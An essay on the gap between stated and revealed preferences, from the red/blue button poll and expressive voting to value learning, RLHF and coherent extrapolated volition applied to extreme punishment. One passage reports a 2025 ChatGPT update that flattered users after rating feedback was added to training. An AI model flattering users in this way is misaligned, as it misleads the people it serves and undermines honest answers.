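# Stated and Real-Stakes Preferences about Catastrophe, Punishment and Power

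## What is being compared, and why it matters for AI

A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose, and a revealed preference is what their actual choices suggest they want. Economists and psychologists have compared the two for decades, mostly on small matters such as the price of a backpack or a trip to the beach. The comparison now matters for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems partly on what people say they prefer, and these systems may have to deal with questions about human extinction, extreme punishment or great power, which almost nobody has ever faced as a real choice.

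### The red and blue buttons

One question of this kind spread across the internet in the spring of 2026. Everyone in the world votes in private by pressing a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. The wording does not cover an exact tie. Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* traces it to a Reddit poll of April 2023. The version the writer Tim Urban posted on X on 24 April 2026 drew over 95,500 votes, 57.9% of them for blue.

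Anyone who saw those posts could vote, so the results are weak evidence about people in general. A better sample comes from YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a web survey of 1,112 US adult citizens between 1 and 5 May. A random half got Urban's wording, and 64% said they would press blue, 19% said red and 17% were unsure. For the other half, yellow replaced blue and purple replaced red, and the results were similar, with 62% choosing yellow, 24% purple and 14% unsure. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the whole sample, or more than 5 points for each half.

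Blue and red are also the colours of America's two main parties, and there are hints that this affected people's choices. Only 49% of Republicans chose blue, while 63% of Republicans in the other half chose yellow. The difference was reversed among independents, with 66% choosing blue and 52% choosing yellow. But each of these groups had only 150 to 210 people, so the differences could be largely noise.

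For a single voter the payoffs look like this:

| The voter presses | More than half press blue | Fewer than half press blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Everyone survives | The voter survives; everyone who pressed blue dies |
| Blue | Everyone survives | The voter dies, with everyone else who pressed blue |

If the voter cares only about staying alive, red is never worse than blue and sometimes better. The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, sets out much the same grid and points out that nobody would die if everyone pressed red. But some people will certainly press blue, and they survive only if a majority does the same. According to Pirate Wires' *Which button would you press* (2026), Urban specified that even toddlers would have to vote, without help.

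We can't infer from the poll how a real vote would go. The poll records what Americans enter in a web form when no one's life depends on it, while a real vote would include the rest of the world and offer no "not sure" button. Blue's margin is also thinner than it looks. If the whole world voted the way YouGov's respondents answered, and everyone who was unsure pressed red, blue would win with 64%. But if a little over a fifth of the people who said blue pressed red out of fear, blue would fall below half, and everyone who still pressed blue, nearly half of humanity, would die.

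There has been one attempt to attach a real consequence to the choice. Pirate Wires reports that Aella, who runs a small social media site called Glosso, had a random tenth of its users choose red or blue, with permanent bans if fewer than half chose blue. The result was reportedly the same as in the other polls, but the article gives no figures, and losing an account on a small website is much less serious than dying.

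### Hypothetical and real-stakes choices

The poll answers are hypothetical choices, made about an imagined situation, and nothing happens as a result. A choice has real stakes if someone will or may carry it out, with consequences for the chooser or for others. This definition includes "may" because experimenters often ask for many choices, draw one at random and carry out only that one.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between average hypothetical answers and average real-stakes choices. Researchers often give it as a ratio. If people say they would donate $30 on average but actually donate $20, the ratio is 1.5. Some definitions count only overstatement. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) review studies from several branches of economics in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. They count understatement too, because in some fields people say they would do less than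 they actually do. Their definition also covers individual people's choices, not only averages. Many studies have examined how large the bias is when money is at stake.

Some "real" choices are more real than others. Haghani and colleagues sort studies by how realistic the comparison was, and most compared a purely hypothetical survey with a laboratory task that involved some real payment or experience. Only seven used a record of what people did without researchers intervening. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) notes that even data from real markets often leave it unclear which options a buyer considered, or what the rejected ones were like. A revealed preference is therefore always inferred from behaviour, and the inference can be wrong.

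### Stakes and decisiveness

The size of the stakes is separate from decisiveness, the probability that one person's answer or vote changes the outcome, so high stakes alone don't make a choice serious.

Suppose an experimenter gives someone $20 to keep or pass on to a charity, and always carries out the decision. Giving costs the participant $20. Now suppose the sum is $2,000, but the experimenter carries out the decision of only one in every 1,000 participants. The sum is a hundred times larger, but the expected cost of giving it away falls to $2,000 × 1/1,000 = $2. In an ordinary survey no decision is carried out, so the expected cost is zero whether the sum is $20 or $20 million.

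A real button vote would mix the two oddly. A voter who presses blue dies if blue falls short, so the choice matters a great deal to the voter's own survival, but it affects everyone else's survival only if the rest of the world splits almost exactly in half. Kreuder calls such a split a near statistical impossibility among more than 8 billion people, but also gives the counterargument that a minute chance of saving billions of lives may still be worth a lot.

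Rough arithmetic shows how that reply could work. If a voter thinks every blue share from 40% to 60% is equally likely, the chance that their press decides the outcome is about 1 in 1.6 billion. A deciding press would save about 4 billion blue pressers, so pressing blue saves about 2.5 lives in expectation, but it also gives the voter a 50% chance of dying. If the voter is instead sure that the share lies between 55% and 70%, the expected number of lives saved and the risk of death both fall to almost zero. What a person should press therefore depends heavily on what they expect others to press, and a survey answer doesn't show what they expect.

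YouGov's respondents faced neither risk, so they could give expressive answers, which show an identity, feeling or loyalty and are not meant to bring about a result.

Haghani and colleagues make a related distinction between *payment consequentiality*, whether the respondent has to pay, and *policy consequentiality*, whether the answer could influence what a government does. One study in their review, by Vossler and colleagues, concluded that people can answer truthfully about public goods in hypothetical settings, provided they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. If that is right, some decisiveness may account for part of the effect that people usually attribute to money.

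### Averages and individuals

Relying on what people say can mislead an observer in two ways. The average may shift once the choice is real, or the average may hold while the answers fail to predict what each individual will do. In the made-up example below, ten people say how much of a $20 payment they would give to a stranger, and the last two columns show two ways the real choice might turn out.

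| Person | Says | Gives, outcome 1 | Gives, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $10 | $1 |
| B | $4 | $16 | $2 |
| C | $6 | $6 | $3 |
| D | $8 | $20 | $4 |
| E | $10 | $2 | $5 |
| F | $12 | $8 | $6 |
| G | $14 | $18 | $7 |
| H | $16 | $4 | $8 |
| I | $18 | $12 | $9 |
| J | $20 | $14 | $10 |
| **Average** | **$11** | **$11** | **$5.50** |

Outcome 1 has no hypothetical bias, but the answers don't help identify who is more generous, because the correlation between what people say they would give and what they actually give is almost exactly zero. In outcome 2, the average amount given is half the average amount stated. That is a large bias, but dividing each person's answer by two predicts what they give to the dollar.

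Something close to outcome 1 happens in elections. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched pre-election interviews to public records of who voted. In the 2008 US presidential election, 9,272 of 11,025 people, or 84.1%, said they were almost certain to vote, and 84.1% of the whole group did vote. Individual predictions were less accurate. Of the near-certain voters, 13.3% did not vote, and 54.7% of the 201 people who said they would not vote ended up voting. Self-prediction, together with age and gender, explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout. Replacing self-prediction with past voting raised this to 10.8%.

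The match in the averages is partly luck, because it depends on leaving out the 1,004 people who said they would "probably" vote, three quarters of whom did. The averages did not match in New Jersey in 2009, where about 66% said they would vote and 41.5% did. That sample was Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, so a drop is not very surprising. These people were also predicting whether they would vote in a real upcoming election, which should be easier than predicting what they would do in an imagined situation.

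The difference between the two failures matters in practice for an AI. A system that advises a government on what the public would accept needs an accurate average of people's preferences, but that average is little help to a system acting for one particular person.

### Why words and acts come apart

People may know what they want and still misreport it. Haghani and colleagues give the example of consumers who suspect that a company is using a survey to set a price, and so pretend to care more about price than they do. Others answer to look good. Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026), an article on the buttons by Steven Conway, a lecturer in games, lists as one possible reason for pressing blue the worry that others might find out about a red press and judge it. Rogers and Aida suggest that some people may have said they wouldn't vote because they hoped it would end the phone call.

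An honest person can also mispredict what they will do. People in a calm state can fail to foresee how fear, pain or desire will change what they want, which psychologists call a hot-cold empathy gap. They can also fail to foresee their circumstances. Someone who sincerely expects not to vote may not anticipate that a campaign volunteer will come to the door, or that all their friends will vote.

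The remaining possibility is that a person has no settled preference until they must choose, in which case they have nothing to report accurately. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of evidence that people often build their preferences while answering. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets with chips worth 25 cents each. The first gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When asked to choose one, people split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the second about 88% of the time, and so did 87% of those who had chosen the first.

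Using real money doesn't reveal which bet those people preferred. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding with special incentives and other controls, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

The wording of the button question may have a similar effect. In a version from Pirate Wires, nothing happens to you if you press red, but if you press blue, you die unless more than half of people also press blue. The payoffs are the same as in the original, but red now looks like the obvious choice. If many people would change their answer between the two versions, neither answer is a good guide to what they would do if the buttons were real.

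### Value learning and its hard cases

In value learning, an AI tries to infer what people want from their words, choices or feedback. The alignment target is what its designers want the AI aligned with, such as instructions, preferences, a set of principles, or idealised preferences (what a person would want if better informed, more reflective or more consistent). The evidence can differ from the target. For example, an AI might watch what people do to work out what they would want on reflection. IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, also treats preferences, instructions, interests and values as distinct targets. It notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, works from preferences that people express. Raters compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they favour.

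Other methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, infer goals from observed actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) names it as one of many approaches that share a set of assumptions. On that view, an aligned AI satisfies the preferences of the person it serves or, if it serves many people, their preferences added together. This depends on having good evidence of what those preferences are. *How to specify an alignment target* describes how designers move from a general idea to a specification and then to something a model can train on. Its example is an early Anthropic assistant, for which the company used only the words "helpful and harmless" and wrote no specification, so much of the meaning had to come from the feedback.

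For everyday requests this does little damage, because people act on the answers, notice mistakes and complain. Preferences about extinction, extreme punishment and great power are harder to check. People rarely make real choices about these things, so there is little behavior to compare with what they say, and the few who do choose, such as jurors or heads of government, are not a random sample of the population. The outcomes are also hard to reverse, and in the case of extinction impossible, which rules out the repetition and feedback that eventually made the gamblers' answers consistent. But opinions on these subjects are plentiful, because giving one takes so little effort. YouGov's respondents, for example, answered its question about human extinction in a questionnaire with dozens of other items.

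## Learning from choices or from statements: the case for each

An AI that has to work out what people want can learn from what they choose, what they say, or both. When the two conflict, it needs a rule for which to trust. Economists have traditionally favored choices.

### Why economists trust choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that made no claims about what goes on in a consumer's head. If a shopper buys tea when coffee was also affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for tea. The theory requires only consistency, so the shopper shouldn't buy coffee on another day when tea is affordable too. If purchases pass a stronger version of this test across many prices and budgets, an economist can treat the shopper as following one fixed ranking and use it to predict new purchases.

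Following this idea, experimental economists usually insist on paying participants according to what they choose, so that picking something they don't want costs them money. With nothing at stake, even honest participants have less reason to think hard, and small motives such as looking generous or finishing quickly can determine their answers.

### What a cheap answer expresses

In *Democracy and Decision* (1994), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky apply similar reasoning to elections, arguing that fully rational voters will not consistently vote for the outcomes they prefer. One vote in a large electorate almost never changes who wins, but voters get the satisfaction of voting a certain way whatever the result. In *Expressive Political Behaviour* (2011), Hamlin and Jennings expect such expressive benefits to dominate when people give up little in outcomes to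 get them.

The argument is easy to write down. Suppose that voting for option A gives a person an expressive benefit *e*, that the person would lose *s* if A won, and that the vote has a probability *p* of deciding the matter. The person votes for A if

*e* > *p* × *s*

*Expressive Voting*, Caplan's lecture notes on the book, gives the example of a vote on going to war. Each voter gets $100 worth of patriotic feeling from voting yes, but the war would cost each of them $100,000. If the chance that a single vote decides the outcome is below 1 in 1,000, they all vote yes, and each ends up $99,900 worse off.

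*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) estimates *p* at about 1/(0.12*n*) for *n* voters when the winning margin could be anything up to 6 percentage points either way. On that formula, *p* falls below 1 in 1,000 at about 8,300 voters, so a small town would be a large enough electorate. The table applies the same reasoning to a personal loss of $10,000.

| Setting | Chance that the answer decides | Weight of a $10,000 loss |
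|---|---|---|
| Buying a car | About 1 | About $10,000 |
| Experiment that carries out one decision in 100 | 1 in 100 | $100 |
| Close election with 1 million voters | About 1 in 120,000 | About 8 cents |
| Survey that nobody acts on | 0 | Nothing |

In the last row, any expressive benefit is enough to determine the answer, however large the imagined loss. A bigger imagined catastrophe may even make this problem worse, if people find it more satisfying to take a stand on a bigger issue.

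When nothing is at stake, people's answers can be harsher than their real choices as well as kinder. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2019) reproduces, Brennan and Lomasky write that voting with almost no personal consequences encourages "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious". They suspect that a secret ballot may favour the malicious kind. If hypothetical answers work the same way, the same person could sound more self-sacrificing about extinction and more vindictive about punishment than they would be if they had to decide.

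In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) tested the idea with 29 students and real money. Groups chose between a fairly even split of the money and a lopsided one, and only people who gained from the lopsided split could vote. A computer then picked one of these potential voters at random and carried out that person's vote, or tossed a coin if the person had abstained. Each potential voter's chance of being picked, *p*, was therefore 1 when there was one potential voter and 1 in 5 when there were five.

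Voting cost 10 points, and the lopsided split was worth an extra 25 points to a voter. A purely selfish student should therefore vote only when alone, because with two potential voters the expected gain from voting is 6.25 points, less than the cost. But under the model, a student who gets 15 points' worth of satisfaction from voting for the even split votes for the lopsided split when alone, abstains when there are two potential voters, and votes for the even split when there are three or more.

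In the experiment, votes for the lopsided split became less common as *p* fell, while votes for the even split showed no significant change. People who cared only about who got the money, for selfish or generous reasons, should have cast fewer votes of both kinds. The result fits the expressive account, but it comes from a small group of students, and *p* never fell below 1 in 7.

### When a tiny chance still matters

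The weak point in the expressive argument is *s*. In the war example the voter counts only a personal loss, but many people also care about what happens to others, and a bigger electorate includes more of them. Edlin and colleagues consider a case where a third of the population votes and a voter thinks the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. The expected total benefit of the vote is then about $250, in a town or in a large country, because the chance of deciding the election shrinks at the same rate as the number of people affected grows. Someone who values a benefit to others at a tenth of a benefit to themselves would value that $250 at $25.

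All this depends on *p*, the probability that one vote is decisive, being small but not absurdly small. Edlin and colleagues put it at around 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million for a US presidential election, and reject another author's figure of 10⁻⁹⁰. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) discusses a rule of thumb that follows from the larger estimates. Under this rule, voting is roughly worthwhile if the better candidate's benefit to the average citizen exceeds what the voter gives up to vote.

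Feddersen and colleagues doubt that concern for others explains their own results. It would fit the data only if voters valued the payoff of some other participants four times as much as their own. But these voters were students splitting small sums, and people may well feel differently about billions of deaths.

Edlin and colleagues extend their argument to opinion polls. In the 1950s, when polls were rare, one of 1,000 people answering a Gallup poll had a real chance of moving a published figure from 49% to 50%, and politicians read those figures. Respondents therefore have a reason to answer seriously when someone might act on the poll. The argument doesn't apply to the red and blue button question, which is hypothetical.

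Caplan also reports an objection from two colleagues, Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen. Nobody feels like a great person after giving a penny to charity, they argue, so it is unclear why anyone would after a vote that sacrifices less than a penny in expectation. If the good feeling shrinks along with the sacrifice, *e* falls too, and the inequality no longer favours expression. Caplan replies by appealing to introspection, which is a weak answer, though Feddersen and colleagues' results give him some support.

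### Choices against written instructions

Even people who answer seriously may be bad at putting their preferences into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with statements as ways of telling an AI what someone wants. Their 267 subjects, all US adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and finally chose from 13 new but similar pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's language model, tried to predict a subject's later choices from only the first 13, and another tried to predict them from only the written instructions.

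The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. The gap is statistically clear but small, less than half a question out of 13. A copy given no information about the subject scored 65%, so the choices added 9 points and the instructions 6.

Just two choices could do as well as the instructions if they were informative. Two easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, raised the score only to 68%. Two hard questions were enough to match the instructions, and so were two questions designed to detect departures from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, which shouldn't reverse the preference under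 the standard theory. Choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people who often reversed their preferences in this way, and there was no significant difference among people who never did.

The instructions could determine a subject's bonus, so people had a reason to write good ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that statements are unreliable when nothing is at stake, though some readers will take it that way. Subjects seem instead to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from the same 13 choices, a second copy of Claude that followed them scored 73%, about the same as with the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' averaged 239. Written instructions can evidently carry the information, although here Claude got it from choices in the first place.

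People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Among subjects for whom the methods differed, 56% picked the better of the two AIs to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance. An AI developer therefore can't ensure that each user gets the better method just by letting them choose.

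The result may not carry over to catastrophes. The subjects earned about $12 on average, including a fixed $5, and the AI had to predict more choices of the kind it had already seen. There are no earlier choices about extinction to show it, and a person's taste for risk with a few dollars is a poor guide to what risks they would accept for humanity. Lotteries also involve no moral question. And Ellis and Huang scored both methods against later choices, so we can't learn from their experiment what to do when someone regrets a choice or disapproves of it. They note that the person's true preference may be unclear in such cases.

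### What choices leave out

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave an example of how choices can mislead. A dinner guest who would like an apple politely declines the last one in the bowl, but takes one if there are two. The guest is consistent, because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one. Samuelson's test still makes the guest look inconsistent, because it shows a preference for nothing over an apple and then for an apple over nothing. An observer who records only the choices will miss the reason for them, but could probably learn it by asking the guest.

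Choices also reflect constraints, habits and mistakes. A family may live beside a busy road because it can't afford to move, and a person may keep a bad insurance policy because changing it is tedious. An economist can include rent and paperwork in a model, but only after learning that they matter.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation would not fix this. Even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation would still have to separate the person's goals from the "planner", the process that turns those goals into actions, with all its biases.

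Someone who gambles every evening may want to gamble and be good at getting what they want. They may instead hate gambling and reliably do the opposite of what would serve them. Or they may have no goals and be following a fixed routine. All three explanations fit everything the person has done and predict the same future behaviour, so no further observation can decide between them. But an AI that wants to help should pay for a trip to the casino in the first case and block the casino's website in the second.

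Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. The strange accounts are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a list of what the person does. A realistic account has to specify every bias and its strength, including why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If a realistic account fits, so does one that reverses both the goals and the planner, and it is only slightly more complex. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI does, some set of goals will fit all its evidence and make the outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible.

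To infer someone's goals from their choices, an observer has to assume something about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree. One source for them is what people say, as when a gambler tells friends they wish they could stop.

Defenders of choices can fairly reply that saying something is also behaviour, so the same puzzle applies to it. The gambler may mean it, or may be saying what the friends want to hear. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Their result undermines the hope of reading values off behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that statements are reliable. It does mean that defenders of choices must decide which choices were mistakes on some basis other than the choices themselves.

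### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff gives a different reason to learn from statements, which is that some of them aren't about the speaker's own wants. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a mountain valley in California. Few of them had visited the valley or expected to if it stayed wild, and many said they would happily go to the resort. But they overwhelmingly thought that the government should not allow it. Many would therefore have paid as consumers for a resort they opposed as citizens.

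The students weren't contradicting themselves. Whether they would buy a ski trip if it were for sale is a different question from whether it should be for sale, and ticket sales are evidence only about the first. A defender of revealed preference would say that the students gave up nothing by opposing the resort, whereas a ski trip costs money. This is the expressive argument again, and it may be right about some of them.

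A student in Feddersen and colleagues' experiment who votes for the even split when the vote hardly counts, but takes the lopsided one when alone in charge, has shown what they would do with power. The vote for the even split may have been an empty gesture, or the student may sincerely think it is fair and give in when the money is within reach. Both readings predict the same votes, so the votes can't show which is right. Which choice an AI should act on depends on its job. If it has to predict what the person will do, it should use the choice they made when alone in charge. If it is helping a group write rules for everyone, the judgement made without temptation may be the better evidence, since one reason to have rules is that people give in to temptation. Extinction, extreme punishment and political power mostly fall under the second case, because they are questions for citizens.

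Social media companies have had a similar problem. They rank posts largely by engagement (clicks, replies and shares), which is a form of revealed preference. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for each user with the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's picks contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said that the political posts it picked made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

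Some of these users may have secretly enjoyed the anger and given the respectable answer. But a click shows only that a post caught someone's attention for a moment, and the users never got to choose between a month of one feed and a month of the other. An economist who wanted to keep using revealed preference could look at which feed people pick when an app offers both, though many people never change a default setting.

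The closest evidence we have from real choices about extinction is how people treat risks to their own lives. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, economists infer that they value avoiding one death at $10 million. Multiplying by 8 billion people gives $80 quadrillion. But this calculation treats extinction as 8 billion separate deaths and gives no weight to the people who would never be born. We can't infer from the workers' wages whether they would agree with that, so the only way to find out is to ask them.

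Defenders of learning from choices can fairly reply that if answers to a survey about extinction are mostly expressive, the lack of other evidence doesn't make them more reliable. An AI should then be very unsure, and neither camp has much to say about such uncertainty.

### What AI developers collect

Researchers have described the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, both as learning from choices and as learning from statements. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace it to revealed preference theory, because it infers what people value from the options they pick. But they also quote a 2022 paper in which OpenAI researchers say the method aligned a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly hired raters and the researchers themselves.

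The description from 2022 seems closer to the truth. Raters do choose between answers, but they don't face the consequences of their choices. For example, they can prefer a cautious answer to a medical question without being ill, or a particular answer about nuclear war without having to make decisions in one.

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated a model's answers, and the number was usually below 100. Some researchers used language models instead of human raters. These figures involve judgement, and they don't cover the latest practice. For instance, the annotators agreed about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still,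 it is worrying for the harder questions if much of the field was learning from statements without having decided what they were evidence of.

Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's replies did at least want the answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it, but the same person may sincerely say that they don't want an assistant that flatters them.

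A few developers have asked the public more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the resulting principles. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its written rules. Their views largely matched the rules, and the company changed some of the rules where they differed.

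These are stated preferences, but they differ somewhat from answers to a poll about imaginary buttons. If the company acts on the result, one participant in 1,000 has a far better chance of changing something than one voter in a national election. Participants who know this have some reason to answer carefully, and a survey can be designed to give them more. But they bear almost none of the consequences if they are wrong, and most of the questions are about how a chatbot should talk, which people can check by using one.

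When the two kinds of evidence conflict, current models differ in how often they follow each. Ellis and Huang gave models both the choices and the instructions of the same person, and looked at the cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models. A user who hands decisions to one of these systems may not know about its tendency.

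## Correcting preferences, or limiting what they decide

When a person's words and choices conflict, an AI doesn't have to follow either. It could work out what the person would want if they corrected their mistakes, or it could ignore some of their preferences. Its designers could also give it another target, such as the standards of a good assistant, and use preferences only as evidence.

We can try all these proposals on one case. Suppose a man called Martin sincerely says that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever. The case is realistic, since Althaus and Harris, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, surveyed six countries and found a minority who say such things in each.

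### What a better-informed person would want

Philosophers developed the idea of correcting preferences mainly to explain what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick, in the 19th century, described a person's good as roughly what they would desire if they foresaw every consequence and could imagine each one vividly. Richard Brandt later asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of the person would want for the actual, less informed one. For example, a fully informed traveller would not need a map, but would want their less informed self to carry one.

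Martin's wish is about what happens to other people, so we could know exactly what is good for Martin and still not know whether to act on his wish. The economist John Harsanyi applied the idea to decisions for a whole society. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he says that such decisions should respect people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

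Harsanyi's theory measures how much people want things by their choices between gambles, but ignores choices made rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that ignoring these choices makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. An official who may discard choices that look rash gains a good deal of power over what other people are counted as wanting.

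The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shares this worry about people, but thinks that a very capable AI needs different rules. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. A friend should make only corrections that Fred would readily accept, and should defer to him if he hears the argument and still disagrees. But an AI that could grant any wish would not help Fred by warning him that a wish was deadly and then granting it anyway.

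Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present views and their corrected ones *distance*. Choosing box B is a short distance away, because Fred would agree as soon as someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, he couldn't understand the conclusion at all as he is now.

### Correcting the wish for eternal punishment

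New facts would remove Martin's wish if it rests on a factual mistake. He may think that hell prevents murders. If so, he should lose interest when he learns that hell deters nobody if it is secret, or once the last possible murderer has died. Learning about a killer's brain tumour or childhood might also change his mind about who is evil. But a retributivist thinks that the suffering of wrongdoers is good or deserved in itself, so no fact about its effects counts against it. If that is Martin's view, full information might reduce the number of people he wants to punish without changing the punishment he wants for the rest.

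Imagining suffering could weaken Martin's wish for punishment or strengthen it. He has probably never tried to picture even an hour of unbearable pain, let alone an eternity of it. Picturing it might horrify him, but picturing what a murderer did to a child might make him angrier. Althaus and Harris quote the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky's extremely detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, which Sapolsky is adamant he never wants to act on. They also quote Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, who wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned perfectly and rejoice in them.

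Appealing to consistency is more promising if Martin also believes that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose a dictator killed 50 million people who would each have lived another 40 years. If he suffered one year for every year of life he took, his sentence would end after 2 billion years. If he suffered a thousand years for each, it would end after 2 trillion. By this reasoning, no finite crime justifies eternal punishment, so Martin has to give up either eternal punishment or proportionality, and consistency alone doesn't determine which. According to an old theological argument, however, a sin against an infinite God deserves infinite punishment. If Martin accepts that argument, his views were already consistent.

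Yudkowsky would also consider the kind of person someone wants to be. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but actually because Fred hates him. Yet Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified at what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky would not treat the murder as part of what Fred really wants. This works because Fred already disapproves of his own hatred, whereas Martin may see his anger as a virtue and wish he had more of it.

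Whether the wish survives therefore depends on why Martin has it, which we can't learn from his answer to a survey question.

The corrected preference may also depend on the order in which a person learns the facts. Martin may dismiss the killer's childhood as an excuse if he hears from the victims first, but he may never get as angry if he hears about the childhood first. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who cares about whether a random pattern in a mathematical game eventually dies out. It is hard to believe that learning more facts would be enough to make them want the same things.

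Having an AI do the explaining adds another difficulty. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), people partly construct their preferences through interaction and hold them at several levels, so it is unclear which level should have authority. If Martin says he is satisfied after a month of conversation with an AI, his satisfaction doesn't show whether the AI helped him think or talked him into something.

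Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different results, as long as each leads to a good place to live. That is a fair reply to most disagreements, but not if one of the results includes hell. His idea of *spread*, meaning how unpredictable the corrected wishes are, is more useful. Where the spread is large, the AI should keep options open and wait. If half the reasonable ways of correcting Martin's wish remove it, the AI should not build anything for him.

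### Extrapolating everyone at once

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this kind of correction to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, then act where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes CEV as a proposal for an extremely advanced AI, to be used only if the designers are extremely confident that they can align it with such a complicated target.

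Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also suggests that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If so, Martin is unlikely to get his hell, even if his wish survives every correction, because a fairly small number of firm opponents could block it. But later in the same paper Yudkowsky decides that these rules may not belong in the initial design, since they could make it too hard for humanity to replace a bad design with a better one.

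Yudkowsky considers how this could go wrong. He imagines that only 20% of people turn out to care about kindness, even after extrapolation. Selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting themselves into hell, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since that rule would harm none of the voters.

Yudkowsky refuses to write basic rights into the AI from the start, because whoever writes them would be imposing their own morality on everyone else. He guesses that at least three out of ten rights on such a list would be wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the whole project but can't change the details.

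This argument is good against a long list of rights but much weaker against a ban on eternal torture. Such a ban is a mistake only if eternal torture is sometimes right, and on most moral views, wrongly sparing someone from it is a far smaller error than wrongly inflicting it. A Last Judge who stopped the project because it included hell would also be relying on their own moral standard, so Yudkowsky's design doesn't entirely avoid the problem.

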